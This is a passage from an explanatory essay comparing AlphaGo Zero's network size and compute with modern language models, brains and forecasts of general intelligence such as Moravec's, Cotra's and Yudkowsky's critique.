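Each expert would then handle fewer than five of the 256 tokens on average. At 4 bits per weight, the chip would perform about 18 FLOP per byte of expert weights read from memory. A dense language model with 4-bit weights would perform about 1,000 on the same 256 tokens, and the larger AlphaGo Zero network performed about 1,400 in batches of eight positions. A mixture of experts therefore needs very large batches, spread over many chips with fast links between them, or its processors will spend much of their time waiting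 for data.

The number of experts can still rise. Moonshot, the developer, says its design changes made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as in its previous model, Kimi K2.

### The cost of serving users

AlphaGo Zero needed to play only a limited number of matches after training. A commercial language model may answer questions from millions of people, and each token it reads or writes takes about 2N FLOP. If T is the number of tokens it processes for users, its total compute is

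6 × N × D + 2 × N × T

Once T is more than three times D, serving the model has taken more compute than training it. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that happens after about 96 trillion tokens. A company that expects heavy use therefore has good reason to choose a smaller N and make up for it with more training text, because the extra compute for training is spent only once, while every answer takes less. This is probably one reason for DeepSeek's high ratios of tokens to weights.

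Serving also places different demands on hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The measure of agent capacity includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. If agent capacity keeps growing faster than raw computing capacity, large mixtures of experts will become cheaper to serve.

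### Reasoning at answer time

Since late 2024, developers have trained language models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Every token of reasoning requires another pass through the network, so the compute for one answer is about 2N multiplied by the number of tokens, where N is the number of weights. A model with a tenth as many weights can write ten times as much with the same compute. AlphaGo's designers faced the same choice between a wider network and more simulations.

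Kimi K3 always reasons before answering, and users can choose low, high or maximum effort, much as a Go player can give a program more time per move. Writing 10,000 tokens would take about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 40 times as much as one self-play move by the larger AlphaGo Zero network. It would also take far more successive steps, because each new token requires a pass through all 93 layers.

A reasoning model's work only partly resembles tree search. AlphaGo Zero's search followed a fixed rule, while the reasoning model writes one continuous text and has to learn during training when to check a step or try another approach.

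### Why GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5

Reasoning models changed how developers divide training compute. Most of it used to go to pre-training, in which the model learns to predict tokens in a large collection of text. Post-training comes next, and during this stage a reasoning model makes many attempts at problems and is rewarded when it succeeds.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. Before September 2024, most language models had about 100 times as much pre-training as post-training. With new post-training methods, tripling the post-training budget improved a model at least as much as tripling the pre-training budget. In Epoch AI's illustrative example, a company that spends $2 million on post-training with the new methods might need only $20 million of pre-training to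 match the performance that $200 million gave before. Epoch AI warns that this tenfold saving is a rough estimate based on limited data and varies between tests.

OpenAI could have applied the same methods to a network the size of GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks competition and a shortage of time, suitable training problems and compute for experiments kept it from doing so. Post-training a larger model takes longer partly because generating each attempt at a problem takes more compute, as was also true of generating self-play games for AlphaGo Zero.

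Each full generation of GPT before GPT-5 used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before, but GPT-5 did not continue this pattern. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, calculates that it would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP to do so. Larger models were still better, contrary to what some commentators concluded. tmychow's *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting* fits a trend to eight of Meta's Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. GPT-4.5, with about ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute, performed at least as well as that trend predicted. However, developers had found ways to get a similar improvement with less compute.

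These comparisons cover only the final training run. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5 probably took more total compute than developing GPT-4.5, because of the experiments run beforehand. It estimates that OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025.

Epoch AI did not expect the shift to smaller training runs to last. By one estimate, post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and at that rate it would take eight months to catch up with a pre-training budget 100 times as large. After that, tripling post-training compute would greatly increase the total budget. Networks have also begun to grow again. Kimi K3 increased both network size and post-training. According to Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review*, Moonshot argues in its technical report that open models had stayed near 1 trillion weights while post-training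 improved, and that better training would eventually reach a limit if networks stayed the same size.

### The largest training runs

The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 1,600 times as much as AlphaGo Zero's 40-day run. Epoch AI still listed it as the largest in September 2026. Epoch AI also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of four to six.

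A larger training run may well have gone unreported. According to Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, the developers of several models disclosed too little for a direct estimate of training compute, so Epoch AI inferred it from the models' performance, including benchmark scores. These estimates are therefore not independent evidence that more compute improves performance. The models trained with the most compute are not always the best. In September 2025, Epoch AI noted that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, although the largest runs had grown much faster.

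Continued growth at five times a year would require more chips, faster chips or longer runs. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, according to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*. But runs cannot keep getting longer indefinitely, because one that starts later with better chips and methods may overtake one that takes too long. Epoch AI expects that growth could slow after 2027 for this reason. Without the third that comes from longer runs, measured on a logarithmic scale, the fivefold annual increase would fall to about threefold, unless developers made up the difference with more chips.

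Using more chips creates technical and financial problems. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said that no single cluster had enough compute to train GPT-4.5, so the company had to divide the work among several. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and that its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. Only part of such a budget goes to the final training run. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs or serving users.

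## What network size says about the gap to general intelligence

The brain has millions of times as many synapses as the larger AlphaGo Zero network has weights. One might infer from this that in 2017 general intelligence, meaning competence across many kinds of tasks, including new ones, was still very far off and would arrive once networks were as large as brains. Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville made a more cautious version of this argument in *Deep Learning*, writing that in retrospect it is hardly surprising that networks with fewer neurons than a leech could not solve sophisticated problems.

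The inference assumes that small size kept AlphaZero narrow, that intelligence increases with the number of neurons, and that general intelligence requires about as much hardware as a brain. DeepMind published AlphaZero's design, so that is the easiest place to start.

### Why AlphaZero could play only one game

AlphaZero's chess network takes 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares as input and has 4,672 move outputs, one for each kind of move from each square. The shogi network takes 362 grids of 9 × 9 squares and has 11,259 move outputs. Neither network can take a Go position as input or produce a Go move. Making the chess network a million times larger would not change this if its inputs and outputs stayed the same.

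DeepMind trained each network on a single game, so extra weights could at most have made the chess network better at chess. DeepMind also gave the program the exact rules, which its search used to work out the position after each simulated move. Such a perfect simulator is rarely available outside board games.

KataGo, David Wu's Go program, shows that at least one of these restrictions had little to do with network size. Its network was about the size of the smaller AlphaGo Zero network but could play on boards from 9×9 to 19×19. A convolutional filter works on a board of any size, so Wu only had to redesign the parts of the network that depended on the number of points on the board.

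The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that AlphaZero's abilities and limits both came from what its designers had built in. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed DeepMind's claim that AlphaGo Zero had learned Go from a blank slate. He describes the abilities of any person, animal or machine as

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

where a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate ways of representing information, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. In a true blank slate, r and k would be zero and a would be close to zero. But DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo Zero tree search, convolutional layers, the layout of the board and the rules of Go. They also made use of the symmetry of the Go board. They left this out for chess, where it would not work, and Marcus counts that choice as human knowledge too. In his account, the number of layers and units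 is just one of many built-in choices.

Marcus compares AlphaGo with DeepMind's 2015 program for Atari video games, which had no tree search and received only the screen pixels, the score and the possible joystick moves. He suspects that this program would have failed at Go, and infers that AlphaGo owed part of its strength to the structure the Atari program lacked. He did not test this, but AlphaGo Zero's rating was more than 2,000 points lower without search, which supports him.

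Marcus also points out that a human player, unlike AlphaZero, can say whether a position is symmetrical, count the stones, try to lose on purpose or learn a new game from its rules. He found no evidence that AlphaZero could use what it had learned in one game to play another. He concluded that its methods might be enough for two-player games without hidden information or chance, but that its success was little evidence of how they would perform on other kinds of task. For general intelligence, he suggested building in ways to represent objects, causes, places and other basic features of the world. At a debate in 2017, the deep-learning researcher Yann LeCun told Marcus that none of these needed to be innate. Marcus describes his proposal as weaker than his criticism of DeepMind's claims.

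The best-known statement of the opposite view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton argues that general methods that can use more computation have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own knowledge into programs. This helped for a while, but progress slowed, and simpler methods overtook these programs as computers became faster. Sutton thinks search and learning are the two methods that seem to keep improving as computation increases.

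Marcus counts AlphaZero's tree search as innate structure, while Sutton counts it as a general way of using computation. Sutton also accepts convolution. Their main disagreement is about whether designers should build in knowledge of things such as objects and space. Sutton thinks the world is too complex for this and that a system should discover such things for itself. His examples support this view for individual tasks, but in 2019 none was a single system with broad abilities.

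DeepMind's next program, MuZero, tested part of this disagreement. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes how it searches without being given the rules for working out future positions:

1. One part of the network turns the current board or screen into a set of numbers called a hidden state.
2. For each imagined move, a second part predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward.
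3. A third part estimates move probabilities and the expected result from each hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does from a real position.

MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi, slightly exceeded it in Go and set a new record across 57 Atari games. Marcus had thought that a system for both board games and video games would probably need more innate machinery than either of DeepMind's earlier systems had. MuZero played both with one algorithm and less knowledge of the rules. But it kept tree search and convolution, and DeepMind still trained a separate network for each game, so Marcus's points about built-in structure and transfer still held.

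MuZero did not need a larger network to play without being given the rules. In Go, each step of its search used 16 residual blocks, compared with 20 in AlphaZero.

In 2022 Reed and colleagues at DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, on many kinds of task. It had 1.2 billion weights, 26 times as many as the larger AlphaGo Zero network but less than 1/80,000 of the lower estimate for the brain's synapses. With the same set of weights, it played Atari games, captioned pictures, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a robot arm. On more than 450 of 604 tasks, it reached at least half the expert score. Gato had seen examples of these tasks in training and was often mediocre at them, so it was not generally intelligent. But its results show that a network far smaller than a brain can have a wide range of skills if its inputs, outputs and training data allow it.

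### Neuron counts and intelligence in animals

Across animals, the total number of neurons in the brain is a poor guide to intelligence. In 2014 Herculano-Houzel and colleagues counted 257 billion neurons in the brain of an African elephant, about three times the usual figure for a human. But almost 98% of them were in the cerebellum, and the cerebral cortex had only 5.6 billion, about a third of the human number.

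Herculano-Houzel argues that the number of neurons in the cortex is a better guide to intelligence than brain size or the brain's total number of neurons. Primates pack many more neurons into each gram of cortex than most other mammals do, so a human can have more cortical neurons than an elephant despite a much smaller brain. Her group found that a golden retriever has about 627 million cortical neurons and a cat about 250 million. A brown bear has about as many as the cat, although its brain is roughly ten times as large.

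Birds fit the idea well. They lack the layered cortex of mammals, but a region called the pallium does similar work. Olkowicz, Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2016 that a raven has about 1.2 billion neurons there, similar to the number in some monkeys, though its whole brain weighs only about 14 grams. Crows and ravens can solve problems with tools, hide food and remember where they put it, and in some experiments they plan ahead.

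| Animal | Neurons in cortex or pallium | Neurons ÷ units in the larger AlphaGo Zero network |
|---|---|---|
| Long-finned pilot whale | 37 billion | 5,100 |
| Human | about 16 billion | 2,200 |
| African elephant | 5.6 billion | 770 |
| Raven | 1.2 billion | 160 |
| Dog (golden retriever) | 0.63 billion | 86 |
| Honeybee, whole brain | about 1 million | 0.13 |

The pilot whale is the most awkward case for Herculano-Houzel. In 2014 Mortensen and colleagues used stereology on ten pilot whales, which are large dolphins, and found an average of 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, more than twice the usual human figure. Herculano-Houzel doubts the count because she expects whales to have only a few billion, based on how neuron numbers increase with cortex size in related land mammals. If the count is right, either pilot whales are far more intelligent than anyone has been able to show, or each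 cortical neuron contributes less to intelligence in a whale than in a human.

Other researchers doubt that any single count could explain intelligence. Chittka and Niven argued in 2009 that much of the extra tissue in large brains adds detail and repetition, such as finer vision or control of more muscles, without adding new kinds of thinking. A honeybee has only about a million neurons, yet bees can learn to choose between patterns according to whether they are the same or different. Barron and Mourmourakis pointed out in 2023 that the link between neuron number and cognitive ability weakens across a wider variety of animals. They argue that the explanation must also include how neurons are connected.

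Differences among people support the critics. Among the 94 Danish brains, the highest count of neocortical neurons was more than twice the lowest, and men had about a fifth more than women on average, but nobody has found corresponding differences in general intelligence.

A count may therefore be informative when brains are built similarly, as with dogs and cats. A convolutional network differs from a human brain much more than a whale's brain does, so ranking AlphaGo Zero between a bee and a dog reveals very little. AlphaGo Zero can only play Go, which neither animal can learn.

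### Moravec's forecast from the retina

Some researchers have used the brain's size or speed to predict when general intelligence would arrive. In one of the best-known attempts, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec started with the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs already did similar work.

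Moravec estimated that the retina detects edges or motion at a million points about ten times per second, and that a computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection. Matching the retina would therefore take a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated that matching the whole brain would take 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec supported this figure with Deep Blue, whose special chips did the work of a computer performing 3 × 10¹² instructions per second, about one-thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He argued that a close match should be expected if Kasparov could use one-thirtieth of his brain's capacity for chess, but Moravec had no independent evidence for that fraction.

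Moravec correctly predicted that cheap machines would perform 10¹⁴ instructions per second in the 2020s. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card launched in January 2025 for $1,999, performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Its 32 gigabytes of memory are far less than the 100 terabytes Moravec thought a brain-like machine would need. No one has turned such a card into a machine with human abilities, so reaching that speed has not been enough by itself to produce general intelligence.

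AlphaGo Zero had already shown that speed alone was not enough for general intelligence. During self-play, one of its machines used 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s solely to play Go. That is about two-thirds of Moravec's figure for a human brain, if one FLOP counts as one instruction.

### Cotra's 2020 forecast

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, tried to fill an obvious gap in Moravec's method by including the computation needed for training. She forecast transformative AI, which she described in the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. This differs from general intelligence, since the economy could grow that fast without any single system that can do everything a person can.

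Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, began with Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain and raised it tenfold because she expected artificial networks to be less efficient. Most networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per weight per pass, and she assumed that a network working at human speed would make between 0.1 and 10 passes per second. These ranges gave her a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

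That number depends heavily on the kind of network. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero performed almost 3 million FLOP per second for each weight. At the same ratio, a machine running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would have only about 3.5 billion weights. Cotra acknowledges that a network could have few weights and use a lot of computation, but she based her estimate on networks she considered more typical.

She then calculated the training compute as

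training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the number of FLOP needed to do one second's worth of human work, P is the number of weights, and K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P. She took α to be about 0.8. H, the effective horizon, is the number of seconds of work needed to tell whether a change has made the network better. For predicting the next word it might be a second, while for learning to run a company it might be years.

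If F grows in proportion to P, a network ten times as large needs about 63 (10^1.8) times as much training compute. Lengthening the horizon from one second to one year multiplies the compute by about 32 million. In this model, uncertainty about the brain's synapse count matters much less than uncertainty about how much experience each lesson requires. This is why the estimates for networks trained in the usual way ranged from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

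Cotra combined several possible routes to transformative AI and assigned a probability to each. The table shows how much compute Cotra assumed training would take for each route with the methods of 2020.

| Anchor | Assumed training compute | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much as a brain uses while growing up | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
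| Genome | Network with about as many weights as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting hours or days | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, lessons lasting months or years | 15% |
| Evolution | As much as all nervous systems used during evolution | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the others | 10% |

Finally, Cotra estimated when an AI project could afford that much compute, allowing for cheaper chips, higher spending and better algorithms. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, her report put the probability of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by the end of the century. Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) gave earlier dates, with a 35% chance by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Progress had been faster than she expected, and she thought training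 with short horizons might be enough.

### Yudkowsky's objection and the replies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the risks of AI, argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that all such forecasts start from the wrong quantity. He thinks the compute needed for general intelligence depends on how much people know about building it. That knowledge grows over time, but nobody can measure it or say how much compute a given level of it would require. The brain shows only how much hardware evolution needed with its own methods.

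Yudkowsky compares computation with energy. A brain uses about 20 watts, but it would be absurd to predict that general intelligence will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers obviously use energy very differently. He thinks that they use computation just as differently, and that this is harder to see only because people know less about how brains compute.

Yudkowsky also tests Cotra's assumptions on Go. She assumed that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a task every two to three years. If that held for the decade before AlphaGo, the methods of 2006 could have produced a professional-level Go program with only 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. Yudkowsky considers this implausible, because in 2006 researchers could barely train networks with several layers. In DeepMind's tests, switching from AlphaGo Lee's network design to AlphaGo Zero's added about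 1,200 Elo points, which supports his view.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then co-led Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky had misread the purpose of the forecast. Karnofsky treats it as a rough upper limit. If training a brain-sized network would work, transformative AI should arrive by the time someone can afford to train one, and a better method would only bring the date forward. Cotra's report also allows for a completely different route.

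This answers the complaint that the forecast ignores new algorithms, but it depends on the brain-sized network working. Yudkowsky doubted that it would. He expected a much larger network of the same kind as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to stop improving not far above GPT-3's level. Karnofsky thought that a similar design, combined with decades of further innovation, was a strong candidate to work.

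Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, finds that Cotra's forecast of growth in spending and chip performance was fairly accurate. Her largest error was assuming that algorithms would become only about 30% more efficient each year. She based this mainly on a study of how quickly the compute needed to match one 2012 image-recognition network had fallen. Later estimates of the gain for leading AI models were about 200% per year, a threefold improvement. Combined with hardware growth, this made effective compute grow 10.7-fold each year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

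Correcting this error would move the forecast date from the early 2040s to the early 2030s. The retrospective describes the gap to be closed as about twelve powers of ten. At 3.6-fold growth per year, closing it takes 12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6, or about 22 years. At 10.7-fold growth, it takes about 12 years. A fuller recalculation by John Crox, using a later version of Cotra's model, gave 2030.

Yudkowsky was therefore right that progress in algorithms would matter more than the biological figures. But that progress came from improving deep learning, and Astral Codex Ten finds no sign yet of the new kind of method he expected to replace it. The retrospective also says that the brain-based estimates match how far AI still seems to be from general intelligence. That match is weak evidence for the estimates, because nobody can check how much compute general intelligence needs until someone has built it.

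### What networks much smaller than a brain can do

Language models give better evidence about size, because they already do work that once seemed to require a human mind. METR, a research organisation, estimates how long a task can take a skilled person before a model's success rate falls to 50%. The figure was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, and it considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Most of the tasks involve software, so a 12-hour score does not mean that a model can do every job that takes a person 12 hours.

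The sizes of these models are secret, but DeepSeek published the weights of its mathematics model, DeepSeekMath-V2, in November 2025. It has 685 billion weights, and by the usual estimates the brain has 146 to 1,460 times as many synapses. DeepSeek reported that the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for university students, where the best human score was 90. The model produced and checked many attempts at each problem, so its success also reflects the large amount of computation it used to answer them.

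Language models also use little compute per word. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 takes about 208 billion FLOP to process one token. At four tokens per second, roughly the speed at which people read, it would use about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s. That is about 1/1,200 of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain and 1/12,000 of Cotra's figure for transformative AI. Models normally run faster than this, and reasoning requires many extra tokens, but a machine can still read and write competently about most subjects without computing as fast as a brain.

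Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, said in interviews in 2023 that the largest chatbots held far more knowledge than any one person, though they had only about a trillion connections (weights) compared with about 100 trillion in the brain. He suggested that the method used to train artificial networks may be better than the brain's at storing a lot of knowledge in a limited number of connections.

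Language models hold far more facts than a person can remember. But a person's synapses also store how to walk, recognise faces, use tools and do many other things a chatbot does not have to learn. Nobody knows how many of the brain's 100 trillion synapses hold the kind of knowledge Hinton compared, so the 100 to 1 ratio does not measure how efficiently each system stores that knowledge.

### Is any system of 2026 generally intelligent?

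Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks of the University of California, San Diego, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that current language models already have general intelligence. They point out that people count as generally intelligent without being perfect or expert at everything, and that it would be unfair to expect more of a machine. The models can hold conversations, solve difficult mathematics problems, write programs and help with research. In a 2025 experiment by Jones and Bergen, people chatted by text with both a person and GPT-4.5. When GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, they identified it as the human 73% of the time.

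Others think too much is still missing. In October 2025 Hendrycks and many colleagues, including Marcus, proposed a test based on ten broad abilities that psychologists use to describe human intelligence. A score of 100% would mean matching a well-educated adult on all ten. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero on storing new long-term memories. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better. In 2026, Astral Codex Ten also treated general intelligence as not yet built.

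The two sides mostly agree about what the models can do but disagree about whether a system must be able to keep learning from experience, as people do, to count as generally intelligent. A language model can use information in the text it is processing, but its weights normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. A network with as many weights as the brain has synapses would still fail that requirement if its developers trained it once and then fixed its weights.

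### Separating size from data and method

AlphaZero and a modern language model differ in size, training data and method, so comparing them cannot show which difference matters. Two transformers of similar size make a better comparison. The chess program that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained in 2024 had 270 million weights and could only judge chess positions. A 2019 version of OpenAI's GPT-2 had 345 million weights and learned to predict text from millions of web pages. It could continue a news story, a recipe or a poem, though often badly. Most of the difference in what the two networks could do came from their training data.

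Size affected how well GPT-2 wrote. OpenAI trained four versions on the same text, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion weights, and the larger versions predicted text better. But a smaller network can outperform a larger one if it is trained on more data, as DeepMind's Chinchilla showed. Better post-training has also let newer models outperform larger, older ones.

The greatest remaining difference between language models and the brain may be how much data they need. Someone who heard or read 30,000 words a day for 30 years would take in about 330 million words. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on about 100,000 times as many tokens. The brain also learns with far more connections. A 30-year-old has at least 100,000 synapses for every second of life so far, while V4-Pro had 20 training tokens for every stored weight.

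A larger network might need less data. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that larger language models needed fewer tokens to reach the same accuracy, and Neumann and Gros found a similar effect in board games. But people also start life with brains shaped by evolution and learn by seeing, moving and talking to others, so the number of synapses may explain only part of why they need less data. No one has trained a network with 10¹⁴ weights on the amount of language a person hears.
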